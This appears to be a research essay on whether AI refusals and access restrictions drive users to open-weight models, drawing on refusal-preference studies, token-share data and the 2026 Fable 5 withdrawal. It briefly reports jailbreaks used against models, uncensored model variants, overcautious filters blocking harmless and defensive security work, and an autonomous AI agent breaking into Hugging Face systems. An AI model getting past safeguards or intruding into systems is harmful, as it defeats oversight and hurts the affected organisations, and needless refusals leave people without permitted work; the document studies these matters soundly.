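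Chinese models also have restrictions on political subjects that American ones lack. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. A user who moves to a Chinese model to escape refusals may therefore meet different limits, although these do nothing to prevent cyberattacks or fraud.

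### What do developers publish about their tests?

Outside evaluations matter more when developers publish few safety results of their own. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays a Reuters report on research by the firm SemiAnalysis. The firm reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to 31 of the models, or 3.6%. The results were available at or before launch for only nine, and the firm found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857.

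The companies may have tested models without publishing the results. For example, Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that a research institute under China's industry ministry had evaluated "general safety issues" (*Pre-deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025). Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also praised safety practices that Chinese law requires, such as incident reporting and labelling AI-generated content.

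Poor disclosure also occurs outside China. Dombrowski and colleagues noted in 2025 that the American company Meta said it had tested its Llama models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks but did not report its methods or results. As far as they knew, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tested its models with the refusals removed, although that is how a determined attacker would use them.

### What does monitoring catch?

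A company that monitors its users can find misuse that its refusals and filters missed. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes how OpenAI monitors requests and bans accounts that raise too many red flags, which adds protection if a jailbreak works. Such monitoring has also taught the public about attackers. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 *International AI Safety Report* cites AI companies' own security analyses as evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyber operations. A company that discovers such a group can ban its accounts, look for other accounts that behave similarly, tighten its filters and warn the targets.

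None of this is possible when attackers run the model themselves. No company has a record of their requests, and investigators may see only the finished attack, with no sign that AI played a part.

The harm that monitoring prevents is much harder to estimate. Companies can report only the misuse they catch, and they choose which cases to publish. A banned group may open new accounts or move to another model, and a careful one may never use a monitored service for its most incriminating work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in 2025 that important gaps remained in the evidence on how well technical safeguards work in the real world. There is therefore no reliable figure for m, the fraction of harm that monitoring prevents. Without one, critics can't show that criminals do more damage with an unmonitored, less capable model than with a monitored frontier model.

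## Do ordinary users leave because of refusals or because open models are cheaper?

The loss of ordinary users from a closed model is a reason to oppose a restriction only if the restriction caused them to leave. A company that moves its customer-service chatbot to DeepSeek to save money would have moved even if the closed model had never refused anything, and fewer refusals would not bring it back. So we need to separate refusals from the other reasons for choosing an open model, which include price, quality, privacy and control.

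### How do people react to a refusal?

People dislike refusals. Much of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two models side by side, and pick the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier to recognise ethical refusals, where the model declines because the request seems harmful or improper, and technical refusals, where it lacks some ability or information, such as today's gold price.

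Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won 4% of the time. Neither kind of refusal gives visitors what they asked for, so the gap between the two suggests that people also resent being judged. The gap remained when Pasch controlled for which models were competing and the length of their answers.

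Visitors were more forgiving of refusals when the request was clearly harmful. Pasch ran the refused requests through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful content. Ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons when the tool flagged the request and 7% when it didn't. They did best on requests involving hate (17%, though from only 41 cases) or illegal activity (15%), and worst on sexual or violent requests (5%). But the tool did not flag 70% of the refused requests, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Longer ethical refusals did noticeably better than curt ones.

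Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used LMArena data to study how users' dislike of refusals could affect the market. They fitted a discrete choice model, which infers from people's choices how much they value each feature of the options. It covers both whether a user makes a risky request and which language model's answer the user then prefers, given that some may refuse. They used it to estimate how moderation policies affect each language model's market share.

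Kireyev and Vitorino found that closed models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but also refused more, which let lower-quality open models compete for risky requests. If every model followed the same moderation policy, open models could lose this advantage and the market could become more concentrated in closed ones. These findings are the most direct support for the idea that refusals send demand to open models, but they apply to risky requests, and most people's requests aren't risky. Only 2.7% of the answers in Pasch's data were ethical refusals.

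A user can also dislike a refusal without leaving. On LMArena, the alternative answer is free and already on the screen. Elsewhere, a refused user has to think of another model, perhaps open an account and pay for it, and do without the history stored in the old one. Many will rephrase the request or drop it.

Others will take only the refused request elsewhere and stay for everything else. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% deliberately used different assistants for different tasks. After a refusal, people like these may lose the lab's protections for that request but keep them for the rest.

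When consumers do leave a service, they seldom settle on an open model. In Zou's June 2026 survey, ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. DeepSeek, the only Chinese service of the eight covered, was the main assistant for 0.6%, although almost 10% had used it in the past month. The survey asked about well-known services, so it would have missed people who run models at home.

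### What do people use open models for?

Businesses and software developers choose models differently from consumers, and much of what researchers know about their choices comes from OpenRouter. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) explains that this company gives developers access to hundreds of models through one standard interface and publishes rankings of the models by tokens processed. Tokens are the word pieces that models read and write, and a model's token share is its fraction of all tokens processed. Switching models on OpenRouter takes little technical work, so developers' preferences should show up there sooner than elsewhere.

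In *State of AI* (2025), Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens. Open-weight models' share of tokens grew to about a third by late 2025. Roleplay, which includes interactive stories and conversations with invented characters, made up about 52% of the tokens that open models processed. Programming came second, at 15–20%. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models appeal to roleplayers partly because content filters often constrain these models less.

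That is a plausible guess, but the researchers saw only the categories of prompts, not the prompts themselves. OpenRouter assigned the categories by running an automatic classifier on about 0.25% of prompts, from users who had agreed to this in return for lower prices. The roleplay category is also mixed. Across open and closed models together, nearly 60% of it was role-playing games and 15.4% was adult content. If open models have the same mix, adult content accounts for about 8% of their tokens. The true figure could be higher, since the classifier may have counted erotic stories set in fantasy worlds as games. Still, closed models would presumably have accepted many of the other roleplay requests.

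Closed models' share of roleplay tokens fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late in the year. Refusals may explain why some roleplayers wanted an alternative, but closed models already refused sexual requests in May. Better and more numerous open models probably explain more of the change. Cost may also matter, because roleplayers mostly use cheap models and generate almost as many tokens as programmers do, which makes price differences add up.

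Some users name refusals as a reason. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examined discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models on their own machines. Members complained of "paternalistic" safety filters, and one compared a model limited for safety to a dull knife. They also valued privacy, working offline and knowing that nobody could change the model without their consent. On cost, one member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home took $20 of electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. Many still preferred closed models when they wanted a job done efficiently. These are enthusiasts, so refusals and control probably matter more to them than to most users. Still, people make models for this audience, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored variants on the Hugging Face site.

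### How much has the use of open models grown?

Open models' token share on OpenRouter rose much further in 2026. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026), Bank of Italy economist Taboga estimated how much of the traffic went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from the four labs (trillion tokens) | The four labs' share |
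|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four labs' share fell by almost two thirds in the first half of 2026, but use of their closed models nearly tripled. Use of everything else, mostly open models, grew more than fifteenfold. That growth is several times larger than everything the four labs' closed models were processing in January, so much of it must have been new use. Some customers may still have given open models work they would otherwise have given to Claude or ChatGPT, but these totals don't show whether they did.

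American organisations have taken part in the shift. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (2026), a Fortune commentary by the investor Mark Minevich, reports that Chinese models processed a record 58% of American firms' tokens on OpenRouter by mid-July. American firms can normally buy any of the leading American models, so restrictions on foreign customers do not explain their choice. Minevich attributes it to price and says DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and GPT-5.5 cost $5.00, about 36 times as much.

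By late November, OpenRouter was processing 210 trillion tokens a week, up from about 7 trillion a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026). Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total, while the three American models processed 19 trillion. A model's country of origin is only a rough guide to whether it is open, since one of the three American models was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, from a family of open-weight models.

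The four most-used models were all "Flash" versions, a name developers usually give their faster and cheaper models. If users had come mainly for the most capable model that would not refuse them, larger models such as Kimi K3 should have ranked higher. Kimi K3 is not especially cheap. Taboga reports that running a standard set of tests on it cost 57% less than on Claude Fable 5, but more than three times as much as on GLM-5.2.

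### Why do token shares exaggerate the shift?

In mid-2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, according to a study Taboga cites, so a dollar bought about eight times as many tokens from an open model. At those prices, closed models with 23% of the tokens would still collect about 71% of the spending. This is only an illustration because prices have since changed, but Minevich reports a similar pattern for 2026, with Anthropic having about 12% of the tokens and roughly half of the spending.

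OpenRouter also ranks models by spending on particular tasks. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports the November figures for writing software, the task on which customers spent the most. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 22% of that spending, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%.

Some models also use more tokens to do the same work. In the tests that Taboga describes, Kimi K3 wrote about 130 million tokens, while the median model wrote about 63 million. If a customer split their tasks evenly between Kimi K3 and a typical model, Kimi K3 would produce about two thirds of the output tokens.

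Token counts also don't measure how many people use a model. Programming prompts often exceed 20,000 tokens, so one busy coding agent can use more tokens than a great many people asking for recipes. *Demand for LLMs* notes that a few apps dominate OpenRouter's traffic. When the developer of one of these apps changes models, it can look as if thousands of users chose to switch, although they may not know which model they are using. Taboga gives the example of Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

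This matters for the displacement argument, which is partly about people who lose protection. A company that uses DeepSeek to sort invoices exposes nobody to bad advice about an overdose. Ten thousand teenagers who moved to a poorly guarded companion app would be much more worrying, even though they would generate far fewer tokens than a large company's agents.

OpenRouter's figures also cover only part of the market. Yicai Global points out that they exclude tokens bought directly from developers or through cloud companies, consumer apps, and models that organisations run on their own hardware. Without direct sales, cloud sales and consumer apps, the figures miss a great deal of closed-model use, including nearly everyone who talks to ChatGPT. Without self-hosted models, they miss open-model use, especially of small models. OpenRouter's customers are probably also unusual, because the company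 advertises "better prices" and "no subscription", which should attract people who compare prices and like to switch, while customers who are content with Claude can buy it from Anthropic.

### Do users readily move between closed and open models?

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, estimated how readily OpenRouter's customers switch between closed and open models when prices change. It used weekly data from 24 August 2025 to 22 February 2026. Developers rarely change an existing model's price, so Lisk grouped models into 20 broader products, such as one company's flagship models, whose average prices changed more.

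Lisk used a nested-logit model, a standard tool for studying how customers choose between similar products. In the simpler logit model, customers who abandon one product spread out over the others in proportion to their market shares. If a tenth of the market uses DeepSeek, about a tenth of the people who give up Claude go there, however different the two are. A nested-logit model allows for closer substitutes by sorting products into groups, or nests. Customers can then be more likely to move within their group than outside it. Lisk made one group of open models and one of closed models, and estimated this equation:

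ln(s) − ln(s₀) = α ln(p) + σ ln(g) + other terms

Here, s is a product's share of the market, p is its price, and g is its share of its own group. The share of the outside option, s₀, is the part of the market that uses none of the products in the data. α measures how strongly customers respond to price, and σ measures how strongly they tend to stay within one group. If σ is 0, the groups make no difference and the model reduces to the simpler one. As σ approaches 1, customers almost never switch groups. Lisk estimated σ at 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 0.87.

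When one closed product became 10% more expensive, use of another closed product rose by about 1.3% on average, and use of an open product rose by less than 0.1%. The effect within the closed and open groups was about 15 times as strong as the effect between them (confidence interval 10 to 49). Even on a platform that makes switching easy, customers who disliked a closed model's price mostly chose another closed model.

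The ratio of 15 depends on the size of the outside option, which Lisk could not observe and assumed was half of the market. At 60%, the ratio rose to 52, and at two thirds the model no longer gave a meaningful answer. Lisk also chose the two groups in advance, so the model can't show whether another division, such as cheap and expensive models, would fit the choices better. It is safer to conclude only that customers moved much more within the groups than between them.

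The result also can't be applied directly to refusals. ChatGPT is a natural replacement if Claude becomes more expensive, but if both refuse to write a sex scene, a writer has to look beyond the leading closed models. Customers who rarely switch between the groups over price might switch readily over refusals, but Lisk's data don't include a measure of refusals to test this.

The data also end before the strongest open models appeared, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and before most of the fall in closed models' token share. Customers may have become more willing to switch to open models since then, but the later fall in share doesn't prove it. If cheap open models mainly attracted new work, closed models' share could fall sharply even though few existing customers left.

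### How much of the shift can price explain?

Lisk estimated that a 10% rise in a product's price reduces its use by about 8%. *State of AI* found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. But *State of AI* compared cheap models with expensive ones, and expensive models tend to be better, which hides some of the effect of price. Lisk tried to isolate that effect by using changes in the number and quality of competing products.

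Neither figure suggests that customers are very sensitive to small price changes, but the price gap between closed and open models is large. If Lisk's estimate held over a much wider range of prices than the data cover, a model at an eighth of the price would get about five times as much use. The Chinese company Xiaomi cut the prices of its MiMo models by as much as 99% in May 2026, according to Minevich, and in July MiMo V2.5 was the most-used model on OpenRouter. The price cut may have contributed to this, possibly along with other factors.

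A low price attracts customers only if the model is good enough. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open models' share jumped when developers released strong new ones, such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and that the gains lasted. Some very cheap models had hardly any users. So customers probably consider only the models that are good enough for a task, and often choose between them on price. Banks, hospitals and public bodies may also need a supplier they trust and can hold liable, which narrows their choice further.

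For businesses that process text or write code in bulk, price is therefore the best explanation of the move to open models. Most of them rarely ask for anything a closed model would refuse, and a supplier charging a fraction of the price would tempt them anyway. There are exceptions, such as security teams whose legitimate work resembles an attack.

Refusals probably matter most to people who want sexual or violent fiction. Many closed models restrict it, these users are especially unforgiving of refusals in Pasch's data, and open models have gained a large share of roleplay. But nobody has measured how many of them would have stayed with a closed model if it had accepted their requests at its current price.

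Zou also ran an experiment in which people chose between hypothetical subscription plans that differed in price, advertising and how the company used their conversations. Price was the main reason for 38% of choices. People would pay an average of $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, but only $2.97 to keep the company from training models on them. The plans did not differ in how often the assistant refused, so the experiment can't show how much refusals matter compared with these factors.

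The result does suggest another way safeguards could drive people away. Companies that monitor accounts for misuse may have staff read suspicious conversations, and some users may leave to avoid this even if the model has never refused them anything. Running a model at home would give these users the privacy they want, which loosening refusals would not do.

Even a count of users who left after a refusal would need a comparison group, because people on OpenRouter often change models. In the most loyal groups of users that Aubakirova and colleagues identified, about 40% were still using the same model five months later. Some users who had left DeepSeek's models came back after a month or more. To isolate the effect of a restriction, researchers would need to study a sudden change in access while prices stayed the same, as in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its two strongest models.

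## What happened when people lost access to a leading model?

A sudden loss of access is a natural experiment. Researchers can compare what people did before and after it and, ideally, compare them with similar people who kept their access.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the block late that month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It reported that output in Italy fell by about 50% for two business days after the block and then recovered.

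The 50% figure refers only to the chance that a developer would publish a software release on a given day, which was about 2.4% to begin with. It applies only to developers who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of their output showed no significant change.

A larger version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), has since replaced this result. It covered over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and found no significant overall change in output. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two business days without ChatGPT. Its mistakes may have been slowing them down, or it may have been distracting them.

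The evidence that people circumvented the ban held up better. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On the first working day after the ban began, Google searches about VPNs were 52 percentage points higher than expected on Google's relative scale, and they averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9%. People who search for a VPN don't necessarily install one, but the increase in Tor use suggests that some Italians did more than search.

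Neither version of the study measured how many people switched to another chatbot. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that uses OpenAI's technology, still worked, but Claude and Google's Bard had launched only weeks earlier. Italians had few good substitutes, which probably helps explain why many looked for a way back to ChatGPT. People who lose access to a model in 2026 have far more alternatives.

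### Regional cut-offs and shadow APIs

Other restrictions have lasted much longer. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers in China and other unsupported countries from using its API, the interface that lets software send requests to a model. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned by firms based in such countries. Chinese customers could switch to Chinese models, but some went to shadow APIs instead.

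Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, searched for shadow APIs in the published code of research papers. They started with 92 projects from two major AI conferences that used language models through an API, and found that 21 used at least one shadow API. They then followed the addresses in that code to other projects and found 17 services in 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places where access to some closed models is restricted, such as China. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four have since closed.

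Zhang and colleagues then tested whether buyers got the model they paid for, checking eight models on each of three popular services. Their method, called fingerprinting, sends a model carefully chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. In trials where the researchers already knew which model was answering, the method was correct 96% of the time.

Eleven of the 24 tests (46%) pointed to a different model from the one advertised. In four of the 11, the substitute was a newer or larger model, so the buyer may not have lost much. But two services that claimed to sell GPT-5 seemed to provide a small open-weight model, GLM-4-9B, and one seemed to sell the small Qwen2.5-7B as GPT-4o-mini. So some customers who think they have got around a restriction have moved to an open-weight model without knowing it.

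A model could match the expected fingerprint and still perform worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched on all three services, but it scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions through each of them, compared with 84% through Google.

The effect on safeguards was inconsistent. When Zhang and colleagues tried several jailbreaks, the shadow versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash gave less harmful answers than the official one. One service's version of GPT-5-mini gave more harmful answers to one type of jailbreak, although its harmfulness scores remained very low. The audit covered only the three services, and the other 14 may be better or worse. It also doesn't show how many people use shadow APIs outside research, or how many affected customers chose a Chinese model openly.

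### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 withdrawal is a closer test of the displacement argument because users had strong open-weight models to switch to. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence.

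Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would disable both models for all customers and keep its other models available. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Access returned the next day.

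The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had used a jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, but if its tests were sound, an attacker could have gotten the same help finding these vulnerabilities without Fable 5.

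Gordon wrote at the time that the order might greatly boost open models, including Chinese ones. Usage data soon seemed to confirm this. The online article *Quantitative Analysis* tracked how many tokens each company's models processed per week on OpenRouter. The table shows the article's figures for Anthropic's share, the share of Z.ai's GLM models, and Anthropic's approximate volume.

| Week in June 2026 | All models (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's volume (trillion tokens) | GLM's share |
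|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before the launch) | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 0% |
| 9–15 (launch and withdrawal) | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 0% |
| 16–22 (GLM-5.2 released) | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 6.7% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the 3.1 percentage points of share that Anthropic lost after the week it launched Fable 5. But Anthropic's volume in the last week was more than a fifth higher than before the launch. Its share fell mainly because use of other models grew faster.

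The zeros for GLM are also wrong, or at least misleading. The same article reports that the older GLM-5.1 was processing about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, which would be almost 2% of the total. The GLM row seems to count only GLM-5.2. In the first week, the shares of the eight companies listed add up to 99.8%, which leaves only about 0.2% for GLM-5.1 and the many other models on OpenRouter. The figures may therefore omit less popular models, in which case a model's rise or fall in popularity could distort its developer's share.

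Data from a similar service, Vercel's AI Gateway, partly support this account. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was among the gateway's top models two weeks after its release. In its first full week, its daily tokens grew about 27-fold and its customers about 80-fold, according to Build Fast with AI (2026). Such large multiples are less impressive for a new model, which starts from a very low base, but GLM-5.2 clearly caught on quickly.

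Vercel's figures cover June as a whole, without separating the days before the withdrawal from the days after, so they don't confirm that Anthropic lost customers because of it. Anthropic's models processed 32% of Vercel's tokens that month and accounted for 61% of the spending. Open-weight models processed 29% of the tokens and accounted for less than 4% of the spending.

### Did the withdrawal send users to GLM-5.2?

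Use of GLM did not rise as soon as Fable 5 disappeared, which suggests that the withdrawal itself did not send people there. Anthropic announced the withdrawal on Friday 12 June, and GLM-5.1 processed 42 billion tokens on Saturday, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday, all below its usual 63 billion. On Tuesday, Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.1 jumped to more than 230 billion. By the end of the week, most of the traffic had moved to the new model.

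This suggests that the launch mattered more than the withdrawal, although there was only one working day between them. GLM-5.1 may also have been too weak to replace Fable 5, and some users may have needed more than a weekend to test alternatives. The brief surge in GLM-5.1 use is hard to explain. *Quantitative Analysis* suggests that coding tools may have sent requests to the model automatically, but has no records that could confirm or rule this out.

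A popular new model can gain users quickly even when access to its competitors isn't restricted. *Quantitative Analysis* cites figures from the research organisation RAND showing that Chinese models' global market share rose from 3% to 13% within two months of the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, although no American lab had just withdrawn its best model. Chinese models had also been ahead of American ones on OpenRouter every week since late April 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Ten days before the order, Tunguz (2026) put open-weight models' share of the tokens from named models on OpenRouter at 69.1%.

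GLM-5.2 also cost about a tenth as much per token as Fable 5. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase tried it while making open-weight Chinese models its default, and the switch helped cut its AI spending nearly in half, according to a report quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *Precarious Times* (2026). Those savings would have been a reason to switch even if Fable 5 had remained available.

Fable 5 was available for only three days, so most users had little time to come to depend on it. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that the research firm Forrester expected limited direct losses because companies had not yet built the model deeply into their systems. People who lost access could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which many had presumably used the week before. *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* reports that GLM-5.2 came second only to Opus 4.8 on three benchmarks of long coding tasks, so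 customers who wanted the best available coding model had good reason to stay with Anthropic.

By a rough calculation, even if every token Anthropic lost went to GLM, those tokens would explain only about a quarter to a half of GLM's growth. Between the first and last weeks, the combined weekly volume of GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 rose by about 1.9 trillion tokens. If Anthropic had kept its launch-week share of 20.7%, it would have processed about 6.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, 1 trillion more than it did. If it had kept its pre-launch share of 19.1%, it would have processed about 0.5 trillion more. The rest of GLM's growth must have come from new work or from other companies' models. Between launch week and the end of June, MiniMax lost more of its share than Anthropic did, and DeepSeek, Tencent and Google also lost share.

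This calculation assumes that Anthropic's share would have stayed constant, but Fable 5 might have raised it further. The order may also have helped GLM in ways that the token counts can't isolate. News reports repeatedly mentioned GLM-5.2 and the withdrawal together, which was valuable publicity, and the order gave companies a reason to have a second supplier ready. Users also could not easily move to OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, because the government had asked OpenAI to limit it to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

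The order probably helped GLM somewhat, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause of GLM's rise. An analyst quoted in *Quantitative Analysis* expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning developers would send some tasks to GLM-5.2 and keep using other models for the rest.

### Did customers come back?

Anthropic seems to have recovered quickly. The Financial Times reported that its revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, but had since rebounded (*Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, copied to the Link mailing list). According to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, the same article put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. That is an increase of 38% in two months.

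Some of the spending that Anthropic lost may have gone to OpenAI, another closed lab. Slash's *Where Businesses Put Their AI Budgets in June 2026* (2026), which uses the financial company's card data, found that OpenAI had gained significant share by 24 June. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic then retook the lead. These shifts are consistent with some businesses moving to OpenAI temporarily, although only the last 12 of the 30 days in the June figures came after the order. Huxiu's *国产大模型到底在多大程度上冲击了Anthropic?* (2026), an analysis of how much Chinese models had hurt Anthropic, also attributes Anthropic's slower growth mainly to its larger size and competition from OpenAI.

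Data from the payments company Ramp show no sudden rush to open models among American businesses after the order. Ramp tracks the use of platforms that offer many models, including open-weight and Chinese ones. Among firms that pay for AI, the share using such platforms rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June, or about a quarter of a percentage point a month, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that the share rose by another 0.2 points in July, to 6.1% in updated figures. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 points that month, to 43.5%, and first-time buyers were still choosing American companies.

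Firms can start using open models without cancelling Claude, so these figures could miss a gradual shift in how much work each model does. The legal technology company Harvey, for example, had built its product on closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but its newest model is based on Kimi K3. Harvey found that it did better than Fable 5 on complex legal tasks, according to Fortune (2026), which suggests that quality attracted the company.

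Ramp's data cover American firms, while the US government aimed its order at foreigners. A German or Japanese company had more reason than an American one to worry about losing access again. So the forecasts that foreign customers would turn to Chinese models could be right even though American customers stayed.

Fable 5 did not do especially well after it returned. In the following month, it made up 6% of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's data bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. Two months after the original release, its share of spending had stalled at about 11%, according to Fortune (2026). Willison relays a different breakdown for July, with 8% of spending on Anthropic going to Fable 5 and 28% to Opus 4.8.

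These figures may be low for other reasons, so they don't measure how many users the withdrawal drove away. Fable 5 was expensive, and it came back on different terms. Anthropic had added a stricter filter, which blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and passed them to Opus 4.8. Most subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after 7 July they had to pay for it with separate credits. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, a policy it acknowledged had downsides for its relationship with customers. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 launched in July as cheaper alternatives.

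If Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of business tokens when anyone could buy it, few businesses relied on it heavily, so withdrawing it could displace only a limited amount of work. A sudden loss of every Claude model would have been a much stronger test of whether losing access drives users to open models.

GLM-5.2 did not keep its position for long either. By mid-September, neither it nor any Claude model was among the ten most-used models in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), though Z.ai's newer GLM 5.3 Flash was fourth. OpenRouter's customers often change models, regardless of why they first tried one.

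### What would a convincing study compare?

Total token counts can't show whether the people who lost Fable 5 were the ones who started using GLM-5.2. A platform such as OpenRouter could find out by tracking anonymized accounts and comparing customers who used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with similar customers who used only Opus 4.8. Both groups could try GLM-5.2 at the same low price when it came out, but only the first group had lost a model.

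Suppose, using invented numbers, that 12% of the Fable 5 users and 8% of the Opus 4.8 users started using GLM-5.2 by the end of June. The withdrawal would then explain about four of the 12 percentage points, and the launch and other causes would explain the other eight. This comparison would work only if the two groups had behaved similarly before. People who try a new model in its first three days are probably more eager than most to try the next one, so researchers would need to check how quickly each group had adopted earlier releases.

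The study should also count the people who returned to Opus 4.8 or moved to another closed model, such as GPT-5.5. Following the same accounts through July and August would show whether customers who tried GLM-5.2 dropped it, kept using it for some tasks or gave up Claude. Researchers would need data from several platforms, because a customer who leaves OpenRouter for a direct contract with OpenAI would otherwise seem to have stopped using AI.

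On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, while its international partners still had to wait. Researchers could also compare what these two groups did in the meantime, although both groups are small and the government did not choose at random who regained access first.

Researchers could learn little about criminals from any of these comparisons. Mythos 5 was available only to trusted partners, and the filters on Fable 5 were designed to block the requests attackers would most want to make. To find out whether attackers switch models, researchers would need records of accounts a lab had banned for misuse, and evidence from later attacks showing which models the same people used next.

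## Do restrictions shut out defenders?

Deciding what a model should refuse is especially hard in cybersecurity, because defenders study the same material that attackers use. A security team has to work out what an intruder's code does to recover from a break-in, and it may have to prove that a flaw is exploitable to show that it needs fixing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from a developer who wants to patch a program or from someone who wants to attack it. A filter that checks only the request can't separate the two, because the difference lies in who is asking and what they will do with the answer.

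A developer therefore has to choose which mistakes to make. In July 2026 Anthropic divided risky security work into two kinds and blocked both. Defenders could apply to have the block relaxed for work with real defensive uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability. The ordinary scheme for exceptions did not cover work with almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware.

The filters on Fable 5 went further and blocked some requests that Anthropic knew were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. With the margin in place, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filter unlocks low-risk work, not dangerous work. But a wider margin also blocks more legitimate work.

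### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the log of the intruder's actions contained more than 17,000 events, and the security team wanted AI to help analyse them. The team first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code and commands.

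The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials that the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, and Hugging Face said such work would usually take days. That comparison shows how much AI sped up the investigation, but not how much the refusals delayed it. Hugging Face did not say how much time it lost before it switched models, which models had blocked it, or whether it had applied for trusted access.

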